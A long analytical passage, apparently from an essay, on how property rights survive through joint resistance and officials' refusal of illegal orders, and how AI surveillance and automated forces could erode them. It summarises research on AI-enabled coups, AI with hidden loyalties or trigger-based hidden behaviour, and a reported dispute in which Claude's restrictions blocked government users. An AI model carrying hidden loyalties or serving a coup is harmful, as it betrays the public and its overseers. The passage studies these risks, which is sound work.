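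The agreement also protected only those who were party to it. Catholics in Ireland fought for James and lost, and the Parliament that had secured English estates against the king helped to redistribute Irish estates. The historian J. G. Simms estimated that the Catholic share of Irish land fell from 22% in 1688 to 14% in 1703.

### The removal of Japanese Americans

In 1942 the United States had most of what the model seems to call for: an old and respected constitution, independent courts, a free press and regular elections. On 19 February, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let the army exclude anyone it chose from military areas. The army used it to remove everyone of Japanese ancestry from California and parts of three other western states. The government held about 120,000 people in camps, roughly two thirds of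 them American citizens.

Families often had about a week to settle their affairs, and they could bring only what they could carry. Dealers went from house to house offering a few dollars for refrigerators and cars. Many farmers had to leave just before the harvest. California barred Japanese immigrants from owning farmland, so many were tenants, who could not farm their leased land from a camp. Owners sold their property for what they could get, lenders foreclosed when the payments stopped, and thieves emptied the churches and warehouses where families had stored their belongings. The government did not confiscate most of the property. Some families fared better. Bob Fletcher, a state agricultural inspector, quit his job to run three families' farms near Sacramento, paid their bills and returned the land after the war.

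In 1983 a federal commission estimated the owners' uncompensated losses at $41 million to $206 million in property and $108 million to $164 million in income, in 1945 dollars. The total was between $810 million and $2 billion in 1983 prices. The range is wide partly because few families still had the records.

The courts gave Japanese Americans little help while the exclusion was in force. In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a curfew on them. In *Korematsu v. United States* (December 1944), it upheld, by six votes to three, the conviction of a man who had refused to leave his home area. On the same day, in *Ex parte Endo*, it ruled that the government could not detain a citizen it conceded was loyal, but the army had announced the end of the general exclusion one day earlier.

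Compensation came slowly. Under a 1948 law, former inmates filed about 26,500 claims worth $148 million, and the government paid out about $37 million. In 1988 Congress apologised and granted $20,000 to each survivor. Some 82,000 people received it, about $1.6 billion in total, but many of those who had lost the most had already died.

In the game's terms, this was the outcome in which the ruler takes from A while B stays out. Congress made it a crime to disobey the exclusion orders, and no member voted against the bill. The national board of the American Civil Liberties Union decided not to contest the president's authority to issue the order. The main Japanese American organisation saw how few allies it had and advised its members to cooperate. Some people gained. A spokesman for white vegetable growers in Salinas told a magazine that people accused them of wanting the Japanese out for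 selfish reasons, and added, "We might as well be honest. We do." Most Americans gained nothing, but they believed the army's warnings about sabotage or didn't care enough to object.

The size of the targeted group also mattered. People of Japanese ancestry made up less than 2% of California's population. In Hawaii, which was much nearer the fighting, they were more than a third of the population and a large part of the workforce, and the authorities detained fewer than 2,000 of them.

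Hadfield and Weingast's account helps explain why a working constitution did so little. Americans had a common rule, because the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take liberty or property without due process of law. But they relied on the Supreme Court to say when someone had broken that rule, and the Court called the exclusion lawful, so citizens who were ready to defend the Constitution got no signal to act.

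The case fits less well with the rule that protects rights in Weingast's model. Under that rule, a group that does not resist when the ruler robs another group later loses its own rights. White Americans did not resist, yet they kept theirs. Joint resistance can therefore keep a large majority secure for generations while a small group remains exposed, and the majority loses nothing obvious by allowing this.

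### When the ruler can see who is organising

AI could weaken joint resistance well before anyone fights. When the ruler takes from both groups, successful resistance saves each of them 6. Let r be the chance that the other group joins in, q the chance that joint resistance succeeds, and c the cost of resisting. A group gains by resisting only if

6rq > c

In the original game, q and c are both 1, so each group will resist if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that the other will too. Now suppose that cameras and phone records let the police find everyone who took part, and that the punishments raise c to 4. Each group will then resist only if it thinks there is more than a two in three chance that the other will. If c rises above 6, neither group will resist, even if it is certain that the other will.

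Censorship can make it harder for citizens to act together. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors left a lot of harsh criticism of the government online but deleted posts that might bring people together in the street, even when those posts supported the government. As a result, people could learn that others were angry but not that others were about to act.

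Until recently, a government needed a great many people to watch everyone. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of 16 million, or one for every 180 inhabitants. Language models can do much of the reading that such surveillance requires. If 16 million people each write 2,000 words a day, they produce roughly 43 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. At ten cents per million tokens, about what the cheapest commercial models charged in 2025, reading all of it would cost around $4,300 a day. The government would still have to collect the messages, which encryption makes difficult, and somebody would have to check the false alarms. Even with the Stasi's files, the East German government did not survive, because by late 1989 there were too many protesters to arrest.

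Some governments are interested in using AI for surveillance. In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to help with the code and sales material for a tool to monitor social media. Its makers said the tool looked for calls to protest against China in Western countries and reported them to the Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this. In October 2025 the company reported banning other accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked for help planning systems to track people, including Uyghurs.

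The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces protest comes from a 2023 study by the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues. They found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that weather favourable to protest then led to less unrest in places that had bought more of it than in places that had bought less. Using the weather helps to rule out the possibility that the purchases went to places that were calming down anyway. But the study relied on news reports to count protests, and it covers a period before language models could read messages in bulk.

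Protest movements have become less successful worldwide. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% did after 2010. The decline began before most governments had useful AI, so AI cannot be the main cause. Chenoweth attributes part of it to movements organising online, which lets them bring out a crowd quickly but makes them easy to watch.

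The laboratory game shows why it matters whether a leader can tell who resisted him. Cason and Mui examined games in which the leader took from one player in the first round, met resistance only from the player he had paid, and kept violating rights in most later rounds. In eight of nine such games, he switched to taking from the player who had resisted. When the experimenters shuffled the players' labels each round so that the leader could not tell who had defied him, the paid players were significantly more likely to resist.

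Communication also helped. In an earlier experiment, where players met only once, Cason and Mui found that leaders respected everyone's rights 7% of the time when the players could not communicate and 25% to 37% of the time when they could. The messages in the 2012 games were private, so players could send them safely. A ruler who could read them would know whom to punish or buy off before anyone resisted.

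### When joint resistance no longer works

Robots and drones would affect q, the chance that joint resistance succeeds. If the ruler takes from both groups and both resist, his expected payoff for the round is 6(1 − q) − 6q, or 6 − 12q. A group that expects the other to resist has an expected gain of 6q − 1 from joining in.

| Chance that joint resistance succeeds (q) | Ruler's expected result if both resist | What a group gains by joining in |
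|---|---|---|
| 100% | −6 | +5 |
| 75% | −3 | +3.5 |
| 50% | 0 | +2 |
| 25% | +3 | +0.5 |
| 10% | +4.8 | −0.4 |
| 0% | +6 | −1 |

Above 50%, the prospect of joint resistance restrains the ruler. Between about 17% and 50%, he attacks even though he expects the citizens to resist, and they may well do so. Below 17%, they are better off submitting. A ruler who considers the later rounds he would lose if overthrown would be more cautious, so the threshold below which he attacks could be well under 50%.

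At zero, the ruler gains 6 in every round by taking from both groups, whatever they do. Promises to help each other don't change that, so the outcome in which rights hold is no longer possible.

The ruler also has no reason to pay B once joint resistance by A and B is harmless. He shared what he took from A only because B might otherwise have joined A in resisting. Sharing with B earns him 2, while taking from both earns him 6. A group that helps a ruler build an automated army, in the hope of sharing what he takes from others, should expect him to take from it as well.

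The political scientist Xu Xu compared Chinese counties and found that local governments arrested more people and spent less on public goods where digital surveillance expanded. He argues that a government that can identify its real opponents has less need to keep everyone else content.

### Tools for the citizens

AI could help citizens notice when a ruler breaks the rules and organise in response. It can read every public contract and court filing, which no newspaper has the staff to do. In Brazil, volunteers built a program called Rosie that has checked the expense claims of members of Congress since 2017 and flagged thousands of suspicious ones. A trusted AI system might also ask people in confidence whether they would strike if a million others did, and tell them only once a million had said yes.

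Finding violations this way requires access to the records. The government won the Korematsu case in 1944 partly by withholding intelligence that contradicted the army's claims about disloyalty. A federal court threw out the conviction in 1983, after researchers found the documents in the archives. Being able to read records faster would have made no difference in 1944, because the files were secret.

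AI can also mislead the people who rely on it. In January 2026, after a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people used AI to "remove" the mask from images of him. The software generated a fake face, and people online named it as that of a man who had nothing to do with the shooting. Ordinary phone videos were much more useful because they let millions of people compare the official account with the footage.

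Citizens usually organise with tools that someone else controls. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app that let users report sightings of immigration agents, from its store after the US Justice Department asked it to. Apple was free to refuse, but when an app depends on one company's store, that company can remove it within hours. Iran's government did not need AI when it cracked down on mass protests in January 2026. It cut off the internet across the country, and its forces killed more than 3,000 people by its own count.

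Nepal is the most encouraging recent case. In September 2025 the government blocked 26 social media platforms, and young people already angry about corruption protested. Police killed 19 of them on the first day, and the prime minister resigned the next day. Thousands of protesters then debated on Discord, a chat service, who should lead an interim government, and their favourite, the former chief justice Sushila Karki, took office that week. AI tools might have helped the protesters organise faster. But they also depended on the army negotiating with them instead of shooting them, and an automated force would negotiate only if whoever controlled it wanted to.

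## Soldiers and officials who can refuse, and machines that could replace them

Nepal's protesters won partly because the army chose to talk to them, and rulers have always had to worry that their soldiers might make such a choice. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume found it surprising that the few govern the many so easily, since the many are always stronger. He wrote that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Egypt's guards, slave soldiers called Mamluks, took the country for themselves in 1250, and Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered an emperor in AD 193 and auctioned off his position.

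Hume thought that governments rest on three opinions: that the government is useful, that it has a right to rule, and that people have a right to their property. A soldier who holds the third opinion may balk at an order to evict families from their homes. Whether he refuses probably depends on what he thinks will happen to him afterwards and what he expects the soldier next to him to do.

### Why officials hold back

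Dragu and Polborn built a model out of those two expectations. A ruler chooses a policy, and a large number of officials each decide how hard to work at carrying it out. If the order is legal, an official who puts in effort e gets a payoff of P(e), which rises up to a point and then falls as the work becomes a burden. If the order is illegal, the payoff is

P(e) − T(ē) × K(e)

K(e) is the punishment an official faces for having taken part, such as prison or a ruined career, and it grows with the official's effort, e. T(ē) is the chance that the ruler loses power and somebody then holds the official to account, where ē is the average effort of all the officials. The harder they work, the more likely the ruler is to survive, so T falls as ē rises.

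Each official therefore has a reason to do what the others do. In Dragu and Polborn's numerical example, officials put an effort of 2 into a legal order. An illegal order has two stable outcomes under the same law and penalties. If the officials expect one another to hold back, each puts in 0.59, and the chance of punishment is 84%. If they expect one another to comply, each puts in 1.88, and the chance is 3%.

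The ruler's payoff is the effort he gets from officials minus the distance between the policy he chooses and the one he wants. When officials hold back, breaking the law reduces that effort by 1.41, so he will accept a policy up to 1.41 away from the one he wants if that keeps him within the law. When they comply, he will accept a distance of only 0.12. Most of the protection in this example therefore comes from what officials expect of their colleagues.

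If officials overlook small offences, they can expect the ruler to commit some. Suppose the law allows policies up to 1.8, the ruler wants 3, and officials refuse only if he goes beyond 2. His payoff is 0.8 (2 − 1.2) if he obeys the law and 0.59 if he does exactly what he wants. Stopping at 2 gives him 0.88 (1.88 − 1), the highest of the three, so he breaks the law slightly.

Rulers can also make officials more willing to obey illegal orders. Dragu and Polborn expect rulers to keep such orders secret, to write vague emergency powers into the constitution, and to appoint relatives or members of their own ethnic group, who will suffer anyway if the regime falls and so have little more to lose by obeying. A ruler can also get a court to approve the order, which removes the threat of punishment. The soldiers who moved Japanese American families out of their homes in 1942 had little reason to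 fear prosecution.

### Moscow in 1991 and Seoul in 2024

On 18 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, cut off President Mikhail Gorbachev in his holiday house in Crimea. The next morning they declared a state of emergency and sent several thousand soldiers and hundreds of tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, climbed onto a tank outside the parliament building and denounced the coup leaders. He also decreed that officials who carried out the coup leaders' orders would face prosecution under Russian law. In the model, this decree raises T for every officer in the city.

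The plotters meant to storm the building on the night of 20 August, using the KGB's Alpha unit, paratroops and interior ministry troops. The officers later said that each commander held back after learning that the others were doing so. Alpha's men also had reason to be cautious because in January they had helped to seize the television tower in Vilnius, where 14 civilians died, and Gorbachev had then denied giving the order. Three young men died in a clash with armoured vehicles in Moscow that night, but the assault never came. The defence minister withdrew the troops the next day, and the police arrested the plotters. The coup's failure also changed who owned property, as Yeltsin declared on 25 August that the Communist Party's property belonged to the state. The Soviet Union ceased to exist by the end of the year.

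Officers had a motive to exaggerate how firmly they had refused, because refusing looked heroic afterwards. The plotters also seem to have been reluctant to give a clear order. The South Korean case is better documented because commanders testified under oath within weeks.

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and banned all political activity. Special forces flew to the National Assembly by helicopter while police blocked the gates. Lawmakers climbed over the fence, and at about one in the morning all 190 who had got inside voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it a few hours later.

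Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to break down the door and drag the lawmakers out. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, said that Yoon had told him to help arrest politicians. Neither man did so, and Yoon disputed both accounts. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. Many others worked slowly, and some soldiers on their way to the election commission stopped at a convenience store for instant noodles. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the Assembly's vote to the citizens who had resisted and to the passive conduct of soldiers and police. That passive conduct is very close to what Dragu and Polborn mean by low effort.

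Korean officers had good reason to expect punishment. In 1996 a court had sentenced Chun Doo-hwan, the general who seized power in 1979, to death, though he later received a pardon. About 13 million South Koreans had seen a film about his coup the previous winter, so every officer could assume his colleagues knew the story. A president also serves a single five-year term, so Yoon would have been out of office by 2027 if he had obeyed the constitution. In February 2026 a court in Seoul sentenced Yoon to life in prison for insurrection. Prosecutors also charged Kwak for sending his troops at all.

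This doesn't prove that fear of punishment stopped the soldiers. Many may have thought the orders were wrong, and the model leaves out officials who object to an act regardless of the consequences for themselves. But a ruler can easily replace a single officer who refuses on grounds of conscience. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against protesters in Beijing. A court martial sent him to prison for five years, other officers took over, and soldiers killed at least several hundred people. Dragu and Polborn draw a similar contrast among the Arab uprisings of 2011. Rulers fell in Tunisia and Egypt, where soldiers did not use force against the crowds, and stayed in power in Bahrain and Syria, where soldiers did.

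### When the agent has nothing to fear

A machine has no career or pension to lose, and the threat of prison does not deter it. If it simply obeys, K is zero, and so is T(ē) × K(e). The machine then works as hard on an illegal order as on a legal one, and the ruler loses nothing by breaking the law.

Machines also affect the people who work beside them. The machines' effort counts towards the average, so the more of the work they do, the safer the ruler is and the less the remaining people need to fear punishment. Dragu and Polborn don't discuss machines, but it is easy to add some to their example. The table assumes that machines always put in an effort of 2 and that people hold back as long as doing so remains a stable outcome.

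| Who carries out the illegal order | Effort of each person | Average effort | Most the ruler gives up to stay legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.41 |
| One machine in ten | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| One machine in eight | 1.89 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Machines only | – | 2.00 | 0 |

Once machines make up about 11% of the staff, refusal by the remaining people is no longer a possible outcome. When machines fill one job in eight, the people in the other seven eighths could still refuse, but each expects the ruler to survive and so goes along. The tipping point depends on the numbers Dragu and Polborn chose. It might be much higher in a real army, and it might not exist at all if soldiers refuse on principle. But the example shows how refusal could collapse long before machines have taken most of the jobs.

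### Coups without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group might exploit this. It discusses AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers, which robots could not do in 2026. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of such an AI, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

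The simplest danger is a workforce of AI systems openly loyal to one leader. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this by default, because lawyers, testers and the public will press for systems that follow the law, but they worry about what happens when a government is under pressure. In one of their scenarios, a government facing a powerful rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will follow illegal orders in some situations, even though nobody intended to build an army for a coup.

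AI systems might also have hidden loyalties: they could appear to serve the public while favouring whoever had arranged their training. The report considers the heads of AI companies the people most likely to arrange this, especially once AI does most of the work of building new AI and few employees are left to notice. Other researchers have already built small demonstration models with hidden behaviour that appears only under a certain condition. Ordinary testing might miss such a loyalty, particularly if the testers had weaker AI than the company they were checking.

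A few people might have exclusive access to powerful AI systems. They could use these systems to design weapons without human staff who might blow the whistle, or to take over robots that an army already owned. They might not need most of the army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from stepping in.

People would still have to design, order and approve these systems, and they could refuse too. But a coup today needs thousands of soldiers, while these systems would need only a few hundred engineers and purchasing officials. They would also have to refuse years before any crime took place. An engineer who leaves a gap in a robot's instructions may think she is meeting a deadline, whereas a Korean soldier outside the Assembly could see what his orders meant.

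Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a state could lose this restraint without anyone planning it. They point out that automating the security apparatus would make a government less dependent on the cooperation of people, who can side with protesters. A police force that replaces retiring officers with machines may only be trying to save money, but a later government would inherit a force that could not refuse orders, and might use it against protesters.

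This seems the more likely way to reach the third row of the table. Nobody would need to hide anything, and voters might well approve. It is also harder to guard against, because a city can buy cheaper patrols without breaking any rule against coups.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

The obvious remedy is to build machines that refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that AI agents should obey a broad set of laws as a person would have to, even when their owners order otherwise. They call an agent that would break the law for its owner an "AI henchman". They are especially worried about governments using henchmen, because officials who refuse illegal orders are one of the checks on a government today, and henchmen would replace them.

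If this worked, it would protect people better than human officials do. A machine that refused every illegal order would put no effort into carrying them out, so in Dragu and Polborn's example the ruler would give up as much as 2 to stay legal, compared with 1.41 when officials hold back. The machine would have no family to threaten. Copies of the same system would refuse together, whereas Colonel Cho could not be sure what other officers would do.

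One difficulty is that the law is often unclear when the order arrives. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in a national emergency. A robot outside the Assembly would have had to decide within a couple of hours, without a court ruling, whether this was such an emergency and whether the decree could stop lawmakers from meeting. It might have reasoned that the constitution lets the Assembly vote to end martial law, which makes little sense if soldiers may block the vote. But a machine cautious enough to refuse in every doubtful case would be useless in a war, and buyers would ask for one that obeyed its commanders when the law was unclear.

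The larger difficulty is that someone could retrain the AI systems to stop refusing. A president has to persuade, bribe or frighten thousands of soldiers to change their minds, but whoever controls an AI system's training can change every copy at once, and the new version will have no memory of the refusal. That might be the company, or equally the government, if it has a copy of the model and the staff to retrain it. Outside auditors could look for such changes, but that protects people only if every new version needs the auditors' approval before it enters service and the ruler cannot replace the auditors.

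### Several suppliers, and people in key posts

Forethought also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and that no one person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. If three companies each build a third of an army's robots, a hidden loyalty in one company's machines leaves the other two thirds unaffected. This protects against an insider at one company, though a third of an army might be enough for a coup, since a few battalions have been enough before. It protects much less against a head of state whom all three companies' machines obey. The government can also stop dividing its purchases among suppliers whenever it signs the next contract.

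Keeping people in a few key posts is another way to preserve the possibility of refusal. Suppose that no attack can go ahead unless ten officers approve it, and that each has a one in five chance of refusing an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Ten people can therefore provide much of the protection against illegal orders that an army would. But a ruler who can choose the ten will look for people who obey. If each has only a 1% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses falls to about 10%. A ruler can't vet a hundred thousand conscripts as carefully, which is one advantage of an army that needs them.

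Rules about human control are also easy to change. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without asking Congress.

Davidson and his co-authors admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards on the way to seizing power. They reply that leaders may never think of trying unless they see a clear opportunity, and that no leader acting alone can remove safeguards such as government oversight and terms of service that the supplier enforces by technical means. A dispute in 2026 showed that a supplier can do much less when it has no technical means of enforcing its terms.

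### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts that neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The company's terms let the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Once Claude is on the Department's systems, Anthropic cannot see what the Department asks it to do, and cannot alter it or shut it down.

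In autumn 2025 the Department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On weapons, it argued mainly that Claude was not yet reliable enough, an objection that better models would weaken.

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the Department had many other suppliers that had never raised these concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. Amodei refused. On the 27th President Trump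 ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours.

The Department's officials defended the designation by writing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. They also complained that the company wanted an "approval role" in operations, referring to a meeting where, according to an under secretary, Anthropic had said the Department would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the same under secretary emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

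On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for publicly criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute behind the designation covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and the court saw no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage it. The court also stressed that the Department was free to choose any supplier.

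A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate exclusion under another statute, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The majority held that the Department had acted because the company refused a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. The majority also said Claude's built-in restrictions supported the finding of risk, since they had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. The district court had viewed one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, less seriously. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

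The decision was two to one and may not last. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, when Congress's own words suggest that lawmakers had different threats in mind.

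The Department has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that a military cannot plan properly if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Voters did not choose Amodei, and it would be odd to rely on the heads of AI companies to prevent coups when Davidson and his co-authors list them among the people most likely to attempt one. But the court found that Anthropic could not switch anything off, and a supplier that can only decline to sell has much less power than one that can switch off an army.

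Anthropic's refusal kept its product out of two uses, at least for now, but it did not stop the Department from looking for another company's model to do the same work. A government with several suppliers can replace any one that refuses, so suppliers are much like Dragu and Polborn's officials, who achieve little by holding back alone. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity. If all the leading companies had insisted on the same two limits, the Department would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or force one of the companies to give way. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic now argues that the appeals ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand. If other companies believe that, they have less reason to join the next refusal.

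Refusals built into the model would be harder to bypass than a contract, but the appeals ruling gives the Department a reason to avoid suppliers that include them. The Department might still accept a model that refused only illegal orders, since it says it wants Claude only for lawful purposes. It would presumably also want its own lawyers to tell the model which orders were lawful. In Seoul, Kwak and Cho had to decide in the middle of the night whether their orders were lawful, and the president had no way to make that decision for them.

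## Owners who are useful to the strong

A ruler whose soldiers never refuse an order may still let people keep their property because he makes more money that way. Farmers who expect to lose their whole harvest have no reason to plant. Britain kept India's landlords and princes because it needed them, but the colonists in Tasmania had no use for the people living there and took the land. Being useful could protect owners who cannot fight back, but only while the strong party gains more by letting them keep their property than by taking everything.

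### A bandit who settles down

The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on this idea. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) gives the example of China in the 1920s, where most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to roving bandits such as White Wolf, whose army he had defeated. Feng robbed people too, but he stayed and did it every year through taxes, so if he took everything, there would be little to take the next year. He also gained by keeping other thieves away, since they were stealing from his taxpayers.

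Suppose people produce 100 when there is no tax, and output falls to 100(1 − t) when the tax rate is t. The ruler collects 100t(1 − t). At a rate of 50%, output is 50 and he gets 25, which is the most he can get. At 80%, output is only 20 and he gets 16. A completely selfish ruler therefore leaves people half of what they make. But if output stays at 100 whatever owners do, he collects 100t and does best by taking everything.

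The table shows the cases between these two. Output at rate t is 100(1 − at), where a is the share of output that would disappear if owners kept nothing. The best rate for the ruler is 1/(2a), capped at 100%.

| Output that would disappear if owners kept nothing | Ruler's best tax rate | Output at that rate | Ruler gets | Owners keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 67% | 50 | 33 | 17 |
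| 50% | 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 25% | 100% | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Owners lose everything well before they become useless. In this example, they lose it once half of output would continue even if they received no reward. A ruler who can tax people and machines separately would take everything the machines make and half of what the people make, so a surgeon would keep more than the owner of a data centre that runs itself.

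The ruler must also expect to stay in power. If a herd of cattle is worth 100 as meat and yields 5 a year in tax, then, ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last less than twenty years gains more by slaughtering it than by taxing it. He may promise not to slaughter it, but no court can hold him to the promise. Olson thinks this is why subjects so often wished their king a long life and accepted his son as heir. By the same reasoning, an AI system that needed the cattle and expected to run for centuries would be a more patient ruler than any king.

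Rulers who also earn income in the market have reason to tax less. If a governing majority earns a third of all market income in the first example, its best tax rate is 25%, because a higher rate would reduce its earnings by more than it gained in revenue. If it earns half, its best rate is zero. A majority that lost its wages to machines would no longer have this reason to limit taxes.

*Political Economy Lecture 2* (Acemoglu, 2026) lists two reasons besides revenue for a ruling elite to tax a productive middle class: to change the price of things the elite buys, such as labour, and to consolidate its political power. A merchant rich enough to pay for an army is both useful and dangerous to a ruler, who may prefer to ruin him.

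### Why an elite might accept equal laws

Olson's ruler stays above the law. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Theory of Equality Before the Law*, ask why an elite that controls violence would ever accept the same punishments as everyone else. In their model, people repeatedly choose how much effort to make for the common good. For ordinary people this might mean work, and for the elite it might simply mean not robbing anyone. Those who shirk lose the benefits of other people's cooperation, and the state can punish them as well. The most effort each person will make is

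ordinary person: δB + g

member of the elite: δB + ρg

B is what each person gets from everybody's effort, δ is the weight people give to the next round, and g is the punishment. The elite chooses ρ, which runs from 0, where its members are above the law, to 1, where they face the same punishment as everyone else.

The elite may want a higher ρ because its members are tempted to shirk too. If they face punishment, they work harder and B rises. Ordinary people then have more to lose if others stop cooperating with them, so they also work harder.

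The table gives a worked example in which half the people belong to the elite, δ is one quarter, and B is 20 times the average square root of effort. The last two columns show B minus the person's own effort.

| Punishment (g) | Who faces it | Elite effort | Ordinary effort | Elite gain | Ordinary gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Ordinary people only | 28 | 34 | 83 | 77 |
| 6 | Everyone | 36 | 36 | 84 | 84 |
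| 50 | Ordinary people only | 33 | 88 | 118 | 64 |
| 50 | Everyone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The elite does slightly better under equal laws when the state can punish only mildly, but better above the law when the state can punish harshly enough to force people to work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that, in general, more power to punish leads to less equality. They contrast this with the simplest reading of Douglass North and Barry Weingast's older theory, in which rulers with more power to take need to bind themselves more firmly. An elite also moves towards equality when extra effort becomes more valuable and when the elite is larger, though half the population is a generous assumption for its size.

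Their historical examples include Athens, where Solon banned debt bondage and the enslavement of citizens after taking office in 594 BC, and Japan after 1868. Japan's leaders faced no serious demand from below for equal laws, but they feared foreign powers and needed the whole country's effort to build industry and an army.

In this model, AI could weaken the rule of law in two ways. Cameras and robots would make punishment more effective, and machines that do people's work would make people's effort less valuable. The model also assumes that the state punishes whomever the rules require it to. Acemoglu and Wolitzky leave open how to keep the enforcers independent, and an elite with its own robot police could exempt itself whenever it liked.

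### Russia under War Communism

Soviet Russia tried something close to a tax rate of 100%. The Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land as soon as they took power in November 1917. They seized the banks that December, cancelled the state's debts early in 1918 and nationalised large-scale industry in June. By the end of 1920 their decrees had extended nationalisation to workshops with more than ten workers, or more than five if the workshop had an engine. In the villages, armed brigades took whatever grain they considered surplus. Historians call this system, which lasted until 1921, War Communism.

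The state got more grain while farms grew less. It collected about 1.8 million tons in 1918–19 and 4.3 million in 1919–20. The economic historian Alec Nove put the harvest at 80 million tons in 1913, 46 million in 1920 and 38 million in 1921. He put the output of large-scale industry in 1921 at about a fifth of its 1913 level. Petrograd had about 2.3 million people in 1917 and little more than 700,000 in 1920, and Moscow lost about half its population.

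More recent work supports the scale of the collapse. In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, Markevich and Harrison (2011) rebuilt Russia's national accounts from output figures for farming, industry and other sectors, and found that national income in 1921 was more than 60 percent below its 1913 level. They warn that the Civil War years are poorly documented, and that the 1913 harvest was unusually large, which makes later harvests look worse. Peasants also had strong reason to hide grain from the brigades.

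War caused much of this. By 1917 national income had already fallen by nearly a fifth, although Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, note that average incomes had held up better than in France or Germany. The Civil War then cut the cities off from Ukrainian grain, Donbas coal and Baku oil. Markevich and Harrison count 13 million premature deaths from 1914 to 1923, mostly from famine, disease and the Civil War. Drought ruined the 1921 harvest on the Volga. No one can say how much output would have fallen if the Bolsheviks had left property alone.

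But there is good evidence that peasants responded to how much they could keep. Before the war Russia exported 10 million tons of grain a year. When the war stopped those exports, officials expected the grain to be sold at home, but it wasn't. Harrison and Markevich attribute this partly to the rising price and growing scarcity of the factory goods that peasants wanted in exchange. So peasants held grain back even when the state offered to pay for it. Under War Communism many of them sowed less, and illegal traders supplied perhaps half of the food in the cities.

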